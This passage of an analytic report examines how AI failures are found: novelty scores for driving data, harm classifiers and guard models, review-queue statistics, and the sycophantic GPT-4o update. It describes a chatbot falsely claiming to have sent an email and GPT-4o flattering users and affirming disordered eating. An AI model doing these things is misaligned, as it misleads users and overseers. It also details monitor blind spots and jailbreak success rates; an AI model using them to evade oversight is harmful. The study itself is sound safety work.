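The researchers could select 1,268 tracks, a track being one object followed through a scene. To check whether a method found rare objects, they counted vehicles larger than 7 metres. A random selection contained 2.6% of these vehicles, and a selection by variance contained 13.7%.

Many of the remaining selected objects were hard to detect for reasons that more training data wouldn't fix. A distant car that returns only a few lidar points is ambiguous however many such cars the model has seen. *IDEAL-M3D* (2025) likewise found that uncertainty-based selection in 3D detection favours the farthest objects. When Jiang and colleagues kept only objects within 50 metres that had more than 200 lidar points, the share of large vehicles rose to 24.6%.

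The filter makes sense for collecting training data but is riskier in a search for failures, because a pedestrian half hidden behind a van may also return few lidar points. More pictures of hidden pedestrians might not help the detector, but engineers would still want to know that the car drove past one without slowing down.

Searching by uncertainty misses confident errors, such as the misread white dogs. Zhang and Gong (2026) argue in *Generative Verification* that nearly every active-learning method for object detection has this problem, because the model being improved also supplies the score.

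Another approach uses an independent model to check the detector. The detector draws a box around an object and labels it. A second model receives only the pixels inside the box, without the detector's confidence, and labels them several times. If its labels disagree with one the detector gave confidently, the image moves up the queue. On MS-COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, this method gained about one point of mAP50, a common score for detection accuracy, per round of labelling. The largest gains came in the early rounds, when confident errors were most common. On another benchmark, methods that select for variety overtook it in later rounds.

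The one-point gain is modest, and it was measured on everyday photographs rather than fleet video. The second model can also check only the boxes that the detector draws. If the detector draws no box around a stopped vehicle in glare, as may have happened in some of the FSD crashes, the second model receives nothing to check. The five detectors have a similar weakness, since an object that all of them miss never becomes a candidate.

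### Novelty and rarity scores

A search can also look for data unlike what the company already has, regardless of the model's confidence. *Towards Explainable, Safe Autonomous Driving with Language Embeddings for Novelty Identification* (2024) defines novelty as how much an unlabelled example differs from the labelled set. The comparison usually relies on numbers from inside a neural network, as the trigger classifiers in Karpathy's patent do. These numbers place each image or clip in a feature space, where similar scenes should lie close together.

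Jiang and colleagues tried this on the same Waymo data. They trained a model to estimate the probability density p at each point of the feature space and gave object x, with features h(x), the rarity score

r(x) = −log p(h(x))

Objects in less crowded regions get higher scores. Large vehicles made up 30.6% of the 1,268 tracks selected this way, more than twice their share when tracks were selected by variance alone. A detector trained with extra labels for 6% of the remaining tracks, and labels from a strong automatic labeller for the others, matched one trained on all the human labels.

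This is good evidence that rarity scores can improve training. It is weaker evidence that they find unknown failure types, because the researchers measured success by counting a kind of object they had chosen beforehand. A trigger that selected vehicles over 7 metres long would have done very well on that count.

Pavuluri, Karkhanis and Mushtaque (2026), in *Asleep at the Wheel*, tested a method closer to a search for failures, meant to rank driving clips so that those most worth a person's time came first. They used V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta that turns a clip into 1,024 numbers. They hid half of each picture, trained a small network to predict the full picture's numbers from the half-hidden picture's numbers, and scored each clip by the prediction error. A clip unlike the training footage should be harder to predict.

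At first this seemed to work very well. On a test of 64 clips, half of them worth reviewing, the ranking had an average precision of 0.89, compared with about 0.50 expected from a random order. Average precision is the mean of the precision values measured at each worthwhile clip in the ranking.

But all the routine clips came from nuScenes, the dataset on which the researchers had trained the small network, while 22 of the 32 worthwhile clips came from other datasets with different cameras and colours. The score had mostly learned to recognise the dataset. The researchers then ran a second test with 83 clips from nuScenes alone, 20 of them worth reviewing:

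| Ranking method | Average precision | Worthwhile clips in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Random order (expected) | 0.24 | 2.4 |
| Prediction error | 0.29 | 3 |
| Distance from similar clips | 0.30 | 2 |
| Classifier trained on human labels | 0.50 | 6 |

Training on about five times as much unlabelled footage did not help. The classifier used the same 1,024 numbers as the novelty scores, so those numbers contained information about which clips were worth reviewing, but the novelty scores did not capture it. The classifier needed 437 clips that two people had marked as worth reviewing or not. In effect, those people had supplied a predefined category, though a very broad one.

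Twenty worthwhile clips are too few for precise estimates, and Pavuluri and colleagues tested only one video model and one way of hiding the picture. They also averaged the numbers over each clip, which can hide a brief or small event. Other designs may do better, but the first test is still a useful warning for carmakers. If a company starts selling cars in a new country or fits a new camera, a novelty score could rank thousands of uneventful drives above a dangerous one in its home country.

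Le, Manhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Learning for Detection of Rare Driving Scenarios*, report a more encouraging result from 100 hours of test drives in Europe. They divided the recordings into six-second windows and described each one by features such as change of speed, weather, lane keeping and time to collision. Their method, Deep Isolation Forest, passes these features through random neural networks and then splits the data at random until each window stands alone. Unusual windows should need fewer splits. If E is the average number of splits a window needs and c is a constant for the size of the dataset, its score is

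s = 2^(−E/c)

so a window that needs very few splits scores close to 1.

The researchers had no labels to test against, so they wrote rules for what should count as an anomaly, such as poor lane keeping in heavy rain. Of the 100 highest-scoring windows, 84 matched a rule, compared with 65 for a simpler method without the neural networks and 12 for a random 100. The random result is puzzling because the rules covered only about 2% of the dataset, so a random 100 would be expected to contain about two matches.

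The bigger difficulty is interpreting the other 16. They could be false alarms or the unlisted failures that an open-ended search is meant to find, but the evaluation counts them as normal either way. Le and colleagues also inspected frames from the most extreme windows and show three convincing hazards, including sudden braking after another car changed lanes without signalling. We can't tell from three selected examples how many of the 16 were real hazards.

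Much of what these methods find is rare and harmless. One of Le and colleagues' rules for anomalies was heavy rain with strong sun, which is unusual but not a driving failure. Jiang and colleagues reported that the rarest objects in Waymo's data included flatbed trailers, a truck's loading ramp and some boxes that labellers had drawn wrongly. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) states more generally that a rare case need not be difficult, even for a model developed without any such cases.

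Novelty scores also miss failures that look ordinary. If a car often rolls slowly through stop signs, those clips will sit in a crowded part of the feature space and score low. The hard braking on an empty road may also score low if the features describe only the scene. Adding speed to the features would help there, but then somebody has to decide which signals matter, much as they would when writing a trigger.

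The opposite problem arises when something new becomes common. Reis and colleagues point out that an anomaly detector learns what is normal from its training data and keeps that definition until engineers retrain and redeploy it. If delivery robots appear in a city, the fleet could keep uploading data about them long after the company has enough examples. They propose that each car keep a running estimate of what the dataset already contains and use it to value new data, but they leave testing this in real driving to future work.

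### Finding categories in recorded failures

Once a trigger or a score has selected a clip, somebody still has to work out what went wrong. Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, hand that job to language models and let them create the categories. They tested the method on three sets of recordings:

- RoboFail, with 100 simulated videos and 30 real demonstrations of robots failing at kitchen tasks, which experts had already sorted into eight failure types
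- 1,500 dashcam videos of collisions and near misses from the company Nexar
- simulated drives in which a small robot crashed into something in an office building

The method first shortens each video. It keeps the frame in which the failure occurs, then moves backwards and forwards from there, keeping a new frame only when it differs enough from the last one kept. It then gives these frames to a vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, and asks it to summarise the scene and infer a plausible cause of the failure. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro.

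Next, OpenAI's o4-mini reads all the explanations and groups them into categories, giving each category a name, a description and keywords. The number of categories isn't set in advance. Because the grouping can change with the wording of the prompt, the model repeats it with several rewordings and merges the results into one taxonomy. Finally, it assigns each explanation to the categories that fit best and marks any explanation that fits none as an outlier, which may point to a failure type missing from the taxonomy.

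Gupta and colleagues used RoboFail to check each step against the experts. As judged by a language model, 76% of the explanations for simulated videos agreed with the experts' own, but only 57% did for the real robot. The final taxonomy covered all eight of the experts' types, whereas single runs covered 90% on average, so merging them helped. In the assignment step, the method had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 85.5%, against 32.4% for matching each explanation to the category with the most similar text.

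The categories for the dashcam videos included rear-end collisions, right-of-way violations at intersections and unsafe lane changes. They closely resembled a US Department of Transportation crash typology. The robot's failures in the office involved thin protruding objects, featureless walls and misjudged gaps. Several matched types that researchers had earlier found by hand.

These matches suggest that the categories are sensible, but they don't show that the method can discover an unknown failure type. Language models' training data probably includes many descriptions of rear-end collisions, so the models could produce a category for them with little information from the videos. A better test would be to look for a failure type that nobody had described before and confirm it independently. The dashcam results are also indirect evidence about automated driving, because people were driving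 the cars.

All the recordings also show failures that a person or a rule had already identified. The office dataset, for example, contains only drives that ended in a collision. The language model can therefore name new categories of failure, but only from drives already selected as failures. If a robot took a dangerous route without hitting anything, the drive would never reach the model. For the same reason, the frequency that the method reports for each category is its share of the recorded failures, not its prevalence in all driving.

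The categories were useful for deciding what to record next. The researchers collected 40,000 extra training samples in parts of the office that resembled known failures, such as places with featureless walls. After training on these, the robot failed in 18% of sampled drives, down from 46%. Training on samples spread evenly over the building reduced failures only to 34%. The comparison is fair because both versions received the same amount of new data, but it covers only one robot in simulation.

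Gupta and colleagues also gave the categories to a vision-language model used to detect trouble as it developed. On 200 dashcam videos, the model reached an F1 of 71.4% with the categories and 54.1% without them. On 200 videos from a different crash dataset, the figures were 77.9% and 69.6%. A classifier trained on labelled crash videos scored 65.3% on the first set but only 25.2% on the second. With the categories, the vision-language model gave an average of 0.61 seconds of warning, during which a car at 100 km/h travels about 17 metres.

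In this last test, the model did better when it was given the categories as a predefined list than when it had no list. An open-ended search can therefore supply the categories for a predefined list, though in this case they could come only from failures that were already on record.

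## Fixed harm categories applied to chatbot conversations

A chatbot provider with a predefined list of harms can check every message against it during the conversation. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built a classifier for sexual, hateful, violent and other unwanted text before releasing ChatGPT. Newer systems use larger models and longer lists, which people still have to write.

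### Building a harm classifier

Building a harm classifier starts with a written policy that defines unwanted content. OpenAI's policy had five main categories: sexual content, hateful content, violence, self-harm and harassment. It divided some of them by severity and described what was allowed, such as sex education or quoting a hateful remark to comment on it. The classifier scored the five main categories and three severe subcategories: sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and extremely graphic violence.

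People then label example texts according to the policy. They often disagree about borderline cases, so OpenAI held regular sessions to discuss these and then made the instructions more precise. For each category, auditors also checked ten texts that labellers had marked as unwanted and ten that the model had scored above 50%. The second ten can reveal unwanted texts that labellers missed, but only those the model scored above 50%.

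Finding enough examples is difficult because most harms are rare. Self-harm appeared in 0.04% of the user prompts that OpenAI sampled and hateful threats in 0.017%, so a labeller who read 10,000 random prompts would expect about four of the former and two of the latter. To get started, the researchers had GPT-3 write examples. Once they had a working classifier, they used it to choose what people should label next, in three ways:

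- They drew some texts at random.
- They drew some that scored above a threshold for a category and so were probably unwanted.
- They drew some that scored close to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain.

Markov and colleagues compared this mixture with random sampling. In each round they scored 500,000 texts from OpenAI's traffic and sent about 2,000 to labellers. About 40% of the texts chosen by the mixture had at least one unwanted label, compared with 3.4% of those chosen at random. Hateful threats made up 0.67% of the mixture's selections and 0.03% of the random ones, or about 13 examples versus fewer than one in a batch of 2,000.

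Training examples from the provider's own traffic matter a lot. A classifier trained only on public data scored 0.063 out of 1 for self-harm on OpenAI's traffic, on a measure that summarises precision and recall. It scored 0.621 after the researchers added 69,000 synthetic examples and 60,000 labelled texts from real traffic.

This procedure is good at finding more examples of the harms already on the list, but it is much less likely to add new categories, because the second and third routes both depend on scores for existing ones. A random draw could include a chat in which the bot falsely claims to have sent an email, but a labeller using the eight categories would presumably mark it "safe", and the next version of the classifier would learn from that label.

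The finished classifier gives each text one score per category, and the provider chooses the thresholds. Responses to flagged messages vary. *Building safeguards for Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes running several classifiers at once, each for a specific type of harm. They are versions of Anthropic's Claude models, some fine-tuned for the task and others only prompted. If a classifier detects an apparent attempt to write spam, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's reply, and in a few cases it can stop the reply. Anthropic also uses human review and investigates patterns of violations, which can lead to a warning or the loss of an account.

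A review queue is the part of this process most like log mining. The provider collects flagged conversations, reviewers read some of them, and their decisions can become new labelled examples.

### Llama Guard and the MLCommons hazard list

The 2022 classifier had a fixed set of outputs, so adding a category meant training it again. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) at Meta made the approach more flexible by putting the list of categories into the classifier's prompt, along with the conversation. The model outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, adds the codes of the violated categories. The probability it assigns to that first word is its score.

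Llama Guard used its own list of six harm categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. Meta's in-house testers labelled 13,997 pairs of prompts and responses. Of the prompts, 3,915 were about criminal planning but only 89 were about suicide and self-harm. A quarter of the data went to evaluation, which left roughly 67 suicide and self-harm prompts for training.

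In some training examples, the researchers deleted from the prompt every category that the text violated and changed the correct answer to "safe". They wanted the model to classify text using only the categories it was given, which is useful for, say, a hunting shop whose chatbot has to discuss guns. But this also trained the model to label harmful text safe when the matching category is absent.

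For older tools that give a separate score for each category, Inan and colleagues took the highest as the overall score:

overall score(x) = max(score₁(x), score₂(x), …, scoreₙ(x))

This formula has no term for an unlisted failure, so it can flag one only if the failure scores highly for something else.

Companies have since partly converged on a common list. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, published the *AILuminate* (2025) benchmark, which lists 12 hazards. According to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026), an ensemble of classifiers scores a system's responses for these hazards and converts the scores to letter grades. Developers who use the same list can compare their classifiers on the same scale.

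Llama Guard 3 Vision, a later Meta model that also handles images, has 13 categories based on the MLCommons list. They include the following, as summarised in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026):

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Violent crimes | Unlawful violence toward people or animals |
| Non-violent crimes | Personal, financial, property, drug, weapons or cyber crimes |
| Defamation | Verifiably false information that injures a reputation |
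| Specialized advice | Financial, medical or legal advice, or guidance on unsafe activities |
| Privacy | Sensitive nonpublic personal information |
| Indiscriminate weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or high-yield explosives |
| Suicide and self-harm | Suicide, self-injury or disordered eating |

The "specialized advice" category is broad enough to cover advice to take a dangerous dose of medicine, but nothing on the list covers a chatbot's false claim to have sent an email. Most of the categories describe content that would be objectionable wherever it appeared. The message about the email is polite and harmless on its face, and it is a failure only because no email went out. A classifier that reads only the text may be unable to tell whether the email was sent.

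Including a harm on the list doesn't guarantee that a classifier will detect it well either. *Poly-Guard* (2025) found that the performance of guard models, which screen a chatbot's messages for harm, varies substantially across risk categories. Test scores can hide this if the test uses the same labels as the training. *Shieldstral* (2026) therefore uses a separate taxonomy for evaluation, with 52 narrow categories whose names and boundaries differ from those used in training. The two taxonomies cover mostly similar harms, so a good score suggests that a classifier has learned more than the wording of its labels. It is weaker evidence about harms that neither taxonomy includes.

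### Classifiers that read a written policy

A conventional classifier learns a policy indirectly, from thousands of labelled examples, so changing the policy requires new examples and more training. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models that take the policy as input. A developer supplies a written policy and a piece of text, and the model reasons about how the policy applies before giving a verdict. OpenAI suggests that a video game forum could use its own policy to find posts that discuss cheating.

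This makes a list much easier to extend. A provider that learns about the false email claims in the morning could write a definition and test it the same afternoon, without first collecting thousands of cases. OpenAI recommends the method for new or changing harms and for those with too few examples to train on.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports results from an internal test that gives each model several policies at once and counts a text as correct only if every verdict is right. The 120b model scored 46.3% and the 20b model 43.6%, compared with 52.2% for Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's own version of the tool, and 43.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning. Accuracy on individual policies can be much higher than these scores. For example, if there were ten policies and errors were independent, a model that judged each policy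 correctly 92.6% of the time would score about 46%.

Both models reached an F1 of 82.9% on the dataset that OpenAI released with its 2022 paper. OpenAI also concedes that a dedicated classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. This limitation matters for serious, well-understood harms, where a provider has the resources to collect the examples.

Following a policy is also a separate skill from recognising harmful content. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tested models on images by changing the policy while keeping the image the same. GuardReasoner-VL-3B, for example, had an average F1 of 59.2 but very low sensitivity to the policy change. It often detected risky content but did not revise its verdict when a different rule applied. These results on images may not carry over to chats, but a provider would be wise to test a new policy on examples before trusting the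 counts it produces.

Computing power is the other constraint. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning used up to 16% of total computing power in some recent launches. In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI therefore runs small, fast classifiers first and passes only the content they flag to Safety Reasoner. The small classifiers are designed for high recall, since Safety Reasoner can reject their false alarms.

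In such a pipeline, the flexible policy applies only to chats that the fixed classifiers pass on. If the provider added its new definition of false email claims to the policy but had no small classifier for that subject, Safety Reasoner would rarely receive a relevant chat. The provider would have to train another small classifier, or pay to run the larger model on a random sample of chats or on all chats.

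### Two toxicity classifiers on the WildChat logs

Providers seldom publish how many listed harms their classifiers miss, but a public collection of real chats gives a rough idea. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to share their conversations. They collected about a million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024, then ran them through both Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, and OpenAI's Moderation API, the public service based on the 2022 system.

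The researchers scored each turn separately, so the figures are shares of messages and not of whole chats:

| | Detoxify | OpenAI Moderation | Either | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User messages | 8.12% | 6.05% | 10.46% | 3.73% |
| Chatbot messages | 3.91% | 5.18% | 6.58% | 2.50% |

Of the messages that at least one classifier flagged, both flagged only 36% of those from users and 38% of those from the chatbot. Zhao and colleagues manually checked messages that only one classifier had flagged and found that most were toxic, though they don't report how many they checked or the exact share that was toxic. They concluded that using several classifiers can raise recall.

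If we assume for the moment that every flag was right, Moderation found at most 58% of the toxic user messages (6.05 out of 10.46), and Detoxify at most 78%. The true recall would be lower still if both missed some messages. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many fish live in a lake. They mark the fish in one catch, count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch, and work out the total from the overlap:

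estimated total = (flagged by A × flagged by B) / flagged by both = (8.12 × 6.05) / 3.73 ≈ 13.2% of user messages

On this estimate, 2.7% of all user messages were toxic but flagged by neither classifier. Moderation's recall would be about 46%, Detoxify's 62%, and the two together 79%.

These numbers depend on strong assumptions. The formula treats the two classifiers' misses as independent, but both probably miss veiled abuse more often than blatant abuse, in which case the true total is higher. False alarms, however, inflate the estimate. The classifiers' categories also differ: Detoxify has one for insults but none for self-harm, while Moderation covers self-harm and violence. A message flagged by only one may therefore fall outside the other's categories. The researchers also set Detoxify's threshold at 0.1, and a higher one would have changed every figure in its column.

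The disagreement between the two classifiers is good evidence that a single classifier misses many toxic messages, even if the exact recall is uncertain. But it provides no information about harms that neither classifier has a category for, and adding a third or fourth toxicity classifier wouldn't help. For example, if a chatbot falsely claims to have sent an email, both classifiers will probably leave the message unflagged, and a comparison of their flags would count this as agreement.

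The same limitation affects the study's measurement of how often well-known jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a chatbot's rules) worked. Zhao and colleagues treated a jailbreak as successful if either classifier flagged the reply. By this measure, the most effective prompt worked 71% of the time. The measure seems reasonable for jailbreaks meant to produce erotica, but a neutrally worded reply containing working malware could easily count as a failed attempt.

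*Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) searches the same WildChat logs for failures but excludes conversations that the metadata marks as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable. It samples 100,000 of the remaining English conversations. A review queue built from toxicity flags would have left out most of them.

### Guard models and harms missing from their training

A classifier may flag a harm it wasn't trained to detect if that harm resembles one it was trained on. Flagged chats are a good place to look for new failures only if this happens often enough, and the recent evidence on that is mixed.

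Sangfor, a Chinese technology company, sells a guard model to businesses. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe three categories of harm that the model had not covered: misinformation about territorial sovereignty, misinformation that could lead to physical harm, and help with gambling. Requests in these categories used ordinary language, so their form did not look like an attack. The researchers write that such gaps are found mainly through customers, and give the example of a bank that complained about gambling requests the guard model had let through.

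They also built a novelty search, which scores each conversation by its average distance from its ten nearest training examples. It clusters high-scoring conversations and sends clusters of at least 30 to staff. This is a sensible addition to a fixed list, but a failure that appears in only 20 chats wouldn't reach staff.

Once staff have confirmed a new threat, language models write examples to train the guard model. The researchers, some of whom work at Sangfor, report that an update takes 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the earlier manual process. These figures also cover updates for new jailbreaks. Training begins only after staff confirm a failure, so the reported times presumably exclude the period when the harm went unnoticed.

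*ProGuard* (Yu, Li et al., 2025) tested what models do when the right category is missing. The researchers removed half the categories from several taxonomies, showed models unsafe content and asked whether it fitted any of the remaining categories. On three text benchmarks, Gemini 2.5 Flash had F1 scores of 17% to 32%, and GPT-4o-mini 32% to 36%. Both tended to force the content into one of the remaining categories. The larger version of ProGuard, a model the researchers trained for this task, scored 57% to 68%.

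The result is mainly relevant to naming harms, because all the content in this test was already known to be unsafe and the models did not have to pick it out from ordinary conversations. The missing categories were also familiar harms. ProGuard's training removed categories from the list at random, so it had probably seen examples of each harm with its category present. A general model that assigns a new harm to an old category may still flag it for a reviewer, but under a misleading name.

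Guard models can choose the wrong category even when the right one is available. In the same study, Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 77% at deciding whether prompts in the Aegis 2.0 benchmark were safe, but it chose the right category for unsafe content only 25% of the time. A reviewer who reads only the conversations labeled "fraud" could therefore miss many others that involve fraud.

Other developers are more optimistic about harm types missing from the training data. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports that its classifier remains robust on categories it had not seen before. In one of its tests across datasets, with training prompts from Aegis 2.0 and test prompts from WildGuardMix, 93% of the test prompts shared little vocabulary with any training prompt. This suggests that the classifier learned something more general than a list of forbidden words. The games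 company Roblox reports in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) that its guard model scored from 69.9% to 86.4% on four benchmarks that included harm types it was not explicitly trained on.

Benchmark averages of this kind mix familiar harms with new ones. Roblox's model also receives a taxonomy with each prompt, so somebody has already named the harm it is meant to detect. The results are useful evidence that a list can be extended quickly, but weaker evidence that the model can detect an unlisted harm, particularly one like Sangfor's gambling requests, which looked like ordinary traffic.

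### Flagged chats or random chats

Suppose a provider has a log of 1,000,000 chats, and its classifiers flag 1% of them, or 10,000. A failure outside the classifiers' categories, such as the false email claims, occurs in 200 chats, or one in every 5,000. The provider's staff have time to read 1,000 chats and must decide whether to read flagged ones or random ones.

If the classifiers flag chats with this failure no more often than other chats, then on average two of the 200 (1%) will be in the queue. The staff read a tenth of the queue, so they will find 0.2 cases on average, the same as in a random 1,000 chats from the whole log. The classifiers therefore don't help them find this failure, although the staff may well think they are reading the riskiest part of the log.

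Neither method is likely to work at this scale, since 1,000 random chats have only an 18% chance of containing even one case. To find the number n that gives a 95% chance, we set the probability of finding nothing to 5%:

(1 − 0.0002)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9998 ≈ 15,000

At two minutes per chat, that is 500 hours of reading.

The answer changes with the overlap between the new failure and the existing flags. Let q be the share of the failure's chats that the classifiers flag for any reason. The queue then holds 200q cases on average, and 1,000 flagged chats drawn at random contain 20q. The last column of the table assumes that each of the 200 chats has the same independent chance q of being flagged:

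| Share of the failure's chats flagged (q) | Average cases in the queue | Average cases in 1,000 flagged chats | Flagged chats to read for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | Impossible |
| 0.2% | 0.4 | 0.04 | Impossible |
| 1% | 2 | 0.2 | Impossible |
| 5% | 10 | 1 | About 3,000 |
| 10% | 20 | 2 | About 1,500 |
| 50% | 100 | 10 | About 300 |

At 1%, the queue has about a 13% chance of containing none of the cases, so the staff could read all 10,000 flagged chats and still miss the failure.

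Reading flagged chats is better whenever q is higher than the overall flag rate, which is 1% here. This can easily happen when the new failure resembles something on the list. In WildChat, Moderation flagged 6% of all user messages but 46% of those that Detoxify flagged. Somebody reading the messages Moderation flagged would therefore find ones that Detoxify also flagged almost eight times as often as somebody reading at random. A new form of harassment might show a similar overlap.

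A harm classifier could easily flag fewer than 1% of false email claims, because they tend to occur in conversations about meetings and invoices, which contain little that looks harmful. If it flags only 0.2% of them, compared with 1% of all conversations, they will be five times rarer among flagged chats than among random ones. Nobody knows this rate, q, for a failure that nobody has found. Ming and colleagues observed that their guard model erred mainly in one direction on an unfamiliar threat, either blocking too much or letting too much through, so q could be close to 0 or 100%.

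Reviewers might read the highest-scoring conversations first instead of going through the queue in random order. That should improve precision for listed harms, but a failure that only weakly triggers a classifier will be near the bottom of the queue. Reviewers also have to recognise the failure. If the review form offers only "correct flag" and "false alarm", a reviewer may mark a false email claim as a false alarm.

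Finding any one failure through random review takes a lot of work, but the same sample can reveal many different failures. If 50 unlisted failures each occurred in 200 chats, a random sample of 1,000 would be expected to include about nine of those chats, regardless of how closely the failures resembled the listed harms. A provider could reasonably spend most of its reviewers' time on flagged chats, because those are where known harms are, and the rest on random ones.

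### Why providers keep fixed categories

A harm classifier uses so little computing power that it can run on every conversation. Anthropic says its classifiers have to process trillions of tokens (the short pieces of text that language models read and write) while limiting the computing power they use. Sangfor's guard model has 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind large chatbots.

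Classifiers are also fast enough to stop a dangerous answer, such as instructions for making a nerve agent, before it appears. Weekly clustering of conversations might find unexpected failures, but only after users have seen the answers, so it cannot replace a predefined list for the most dangerous harms.

Fixed definitions also make enforcement more consistent. Two users who send the same message should get the same treatment, and a user who loses an account should be able to find out which rule they broke. OpenAI's effort to settle borderline cases in its labelling instructions helps with this. An open-ended search that describes each problem in new words is a poor basis for deciding whom to ban.

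Finally, a fixed definition lets researchers compare counts across datasets. Zhao and colleagues ran the same classifier on several datasets, and it flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat, 3.08% in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M (another collection of real chats), and 0.16% in ShareGPT. They suspect that WildChat's anonymity attracted people who wanted to discuss things they would avoid on a service that requires registration. If so, the differences reflect who uses each service, and WildChat's 6% would be a bad estimate for ChatGPT as a whole.

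Comparisons over time also need care. In April and May 2023, WildChat's chatbot messages were toxic more often than its users' messages. The rate dropped sharply after June, which the researchers attribute mainly to an OpenAI model update on June 27. The update may explain the drop, but the mix of models also changed at about that time because the researchers' GPT-4 service was suspended from July to October for lack of money. Later data are even harder to interpret. WildChat now has a version with 4.8 million conversations running to July 2025. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in its daily conversations late in that period, and used only conversations from before September 2024 to avoid most of this irregular activity.

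Besides using a fixed list of harms, Anthropic looks for misuse that its existing detection systems might miss, for instance by checking for unusual spikes in account activity and following hacker forums. Its clustering of conversations has also revealed some gaps in its classifiers.

### Running a new classifier over stored chats

A provider that has kept its conversation logs can apply a new harm category to past conversations. For example, WildChat ran two harm classifiers over conversations collected across a year, and OpenAI has since replayed WildChat conversations through newer models.

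Suppose the provider with 1,000,000 stored chats learns of the false email claims and writes a classifier for them. If it catches 90% of the 200 cases and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other chats, it will return 180 real cases and about 1,000 false alarms. Only 15% of its flags will be correct, but reviewers can check them all in about 39 hours, whereas they would have to read random chats for 500 hours to have a good chance of finding a single case. They can then see when the failure began and whether a model update made it worse.

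Rescoring also keeps trends comparable when the classifier changes. If the old version flagged 1% of chats in May and the new version flags 2% in June, the provider can't tell whether behaviour changed. It can find out by running the new version on May's chats, if they still exist.

Providers often can't apply a new harm category to old conversations because the text no longer exists. Users delete conversations, and a provider may delete the rest after a set period. If it keeps chats for 30 days and learns in June of a failure that began in March, it can count recent cases but can't compare them with the months before. Some business customers also have zero-retention agreements, under which the provider doesn't store their conversations after answering. A classifier may still be able to check those messages as they pass through and count matches for categories that exist at the time, but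 the provider can't apply later categories to them because it has no stored text.

The missing chats can also bias the result. Suppose 400,000 of the million chats came from businesses with zero-retention agreements, and those chats contained 150 of the 200 false claims because these businesses use the chatbot for email more than other customers do. Even a perfect classifier would find only 50 cases in the remaining 600,000 chats, so the provider would estimate the prevalence at 0.008% when it was 0.02%.

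Keeping flagged chats longer than others makes sense for investigating abuse, but it would cause a different bias. After a few months, the archive would consist mostly of conversations the old classifiers had selected. If those classifiers flagged 1% of the 200 false email claims, only about two would remain for a new classifier to find.

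## ChatGPT failures that had no category when they appeared

A provider can search its stored chats for a new kind of failure only after somebody has noticed it. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI dealt with three ChatGPT failures that its launch tests did not measure: excessive agreement with users, long conversations that reinforced delusions, and a habit of mentioning goblins. OpenAI already had a name for excessive agreement and had published tools that could detect some of the behaviour behind the delusions, but its routine testing did not measure excessive agreement or use those tools.

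### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the second of two post-mortems, the model also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

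Some of ChatGPT's replies might have matched a listed harm. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about hunger pangs, which ChatGPT supplied. Some harm lists include disordered eating, so a classifier could well flag that reply, but it would be unlikely to flag one that called a poor business plan brilliant.

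OpenAI had run several checks before the release:

- Offline evaluations, which are fixed test sets for maths, coding, personality and so on, generally looked good.
- Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with direct harms by malicious users. They also covered high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health.
- In A/B tests, a small number of users tried the new version while OpenAI tracked their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage. They seemed to like it.
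- Experienced staff chatted with the model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some of them said that its behaviour felt slightly off.

None of the deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy, even though OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged it. OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the launch process.

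The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching this fault. The update had introduced a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. But the A/B tests used the same kind of ratings, so if users give flattery a thumbs-up, training will produce more flattery and the tests will show an improvement. This is an inference from OpenAI's description of the process, though OpenAI accepts that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The first post-mortem, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

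The vibe check was the most open-ended of these checks, since testers could describe whatever bothered them. OpenAI writes that the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. However, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation reprinted in Khaleej Times, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the version too eager to validate users. Three employees said that the team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The Decoder summarises the same investigation as saying that the team warned against the release. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed sycophancy internally but did not record it as a test result.

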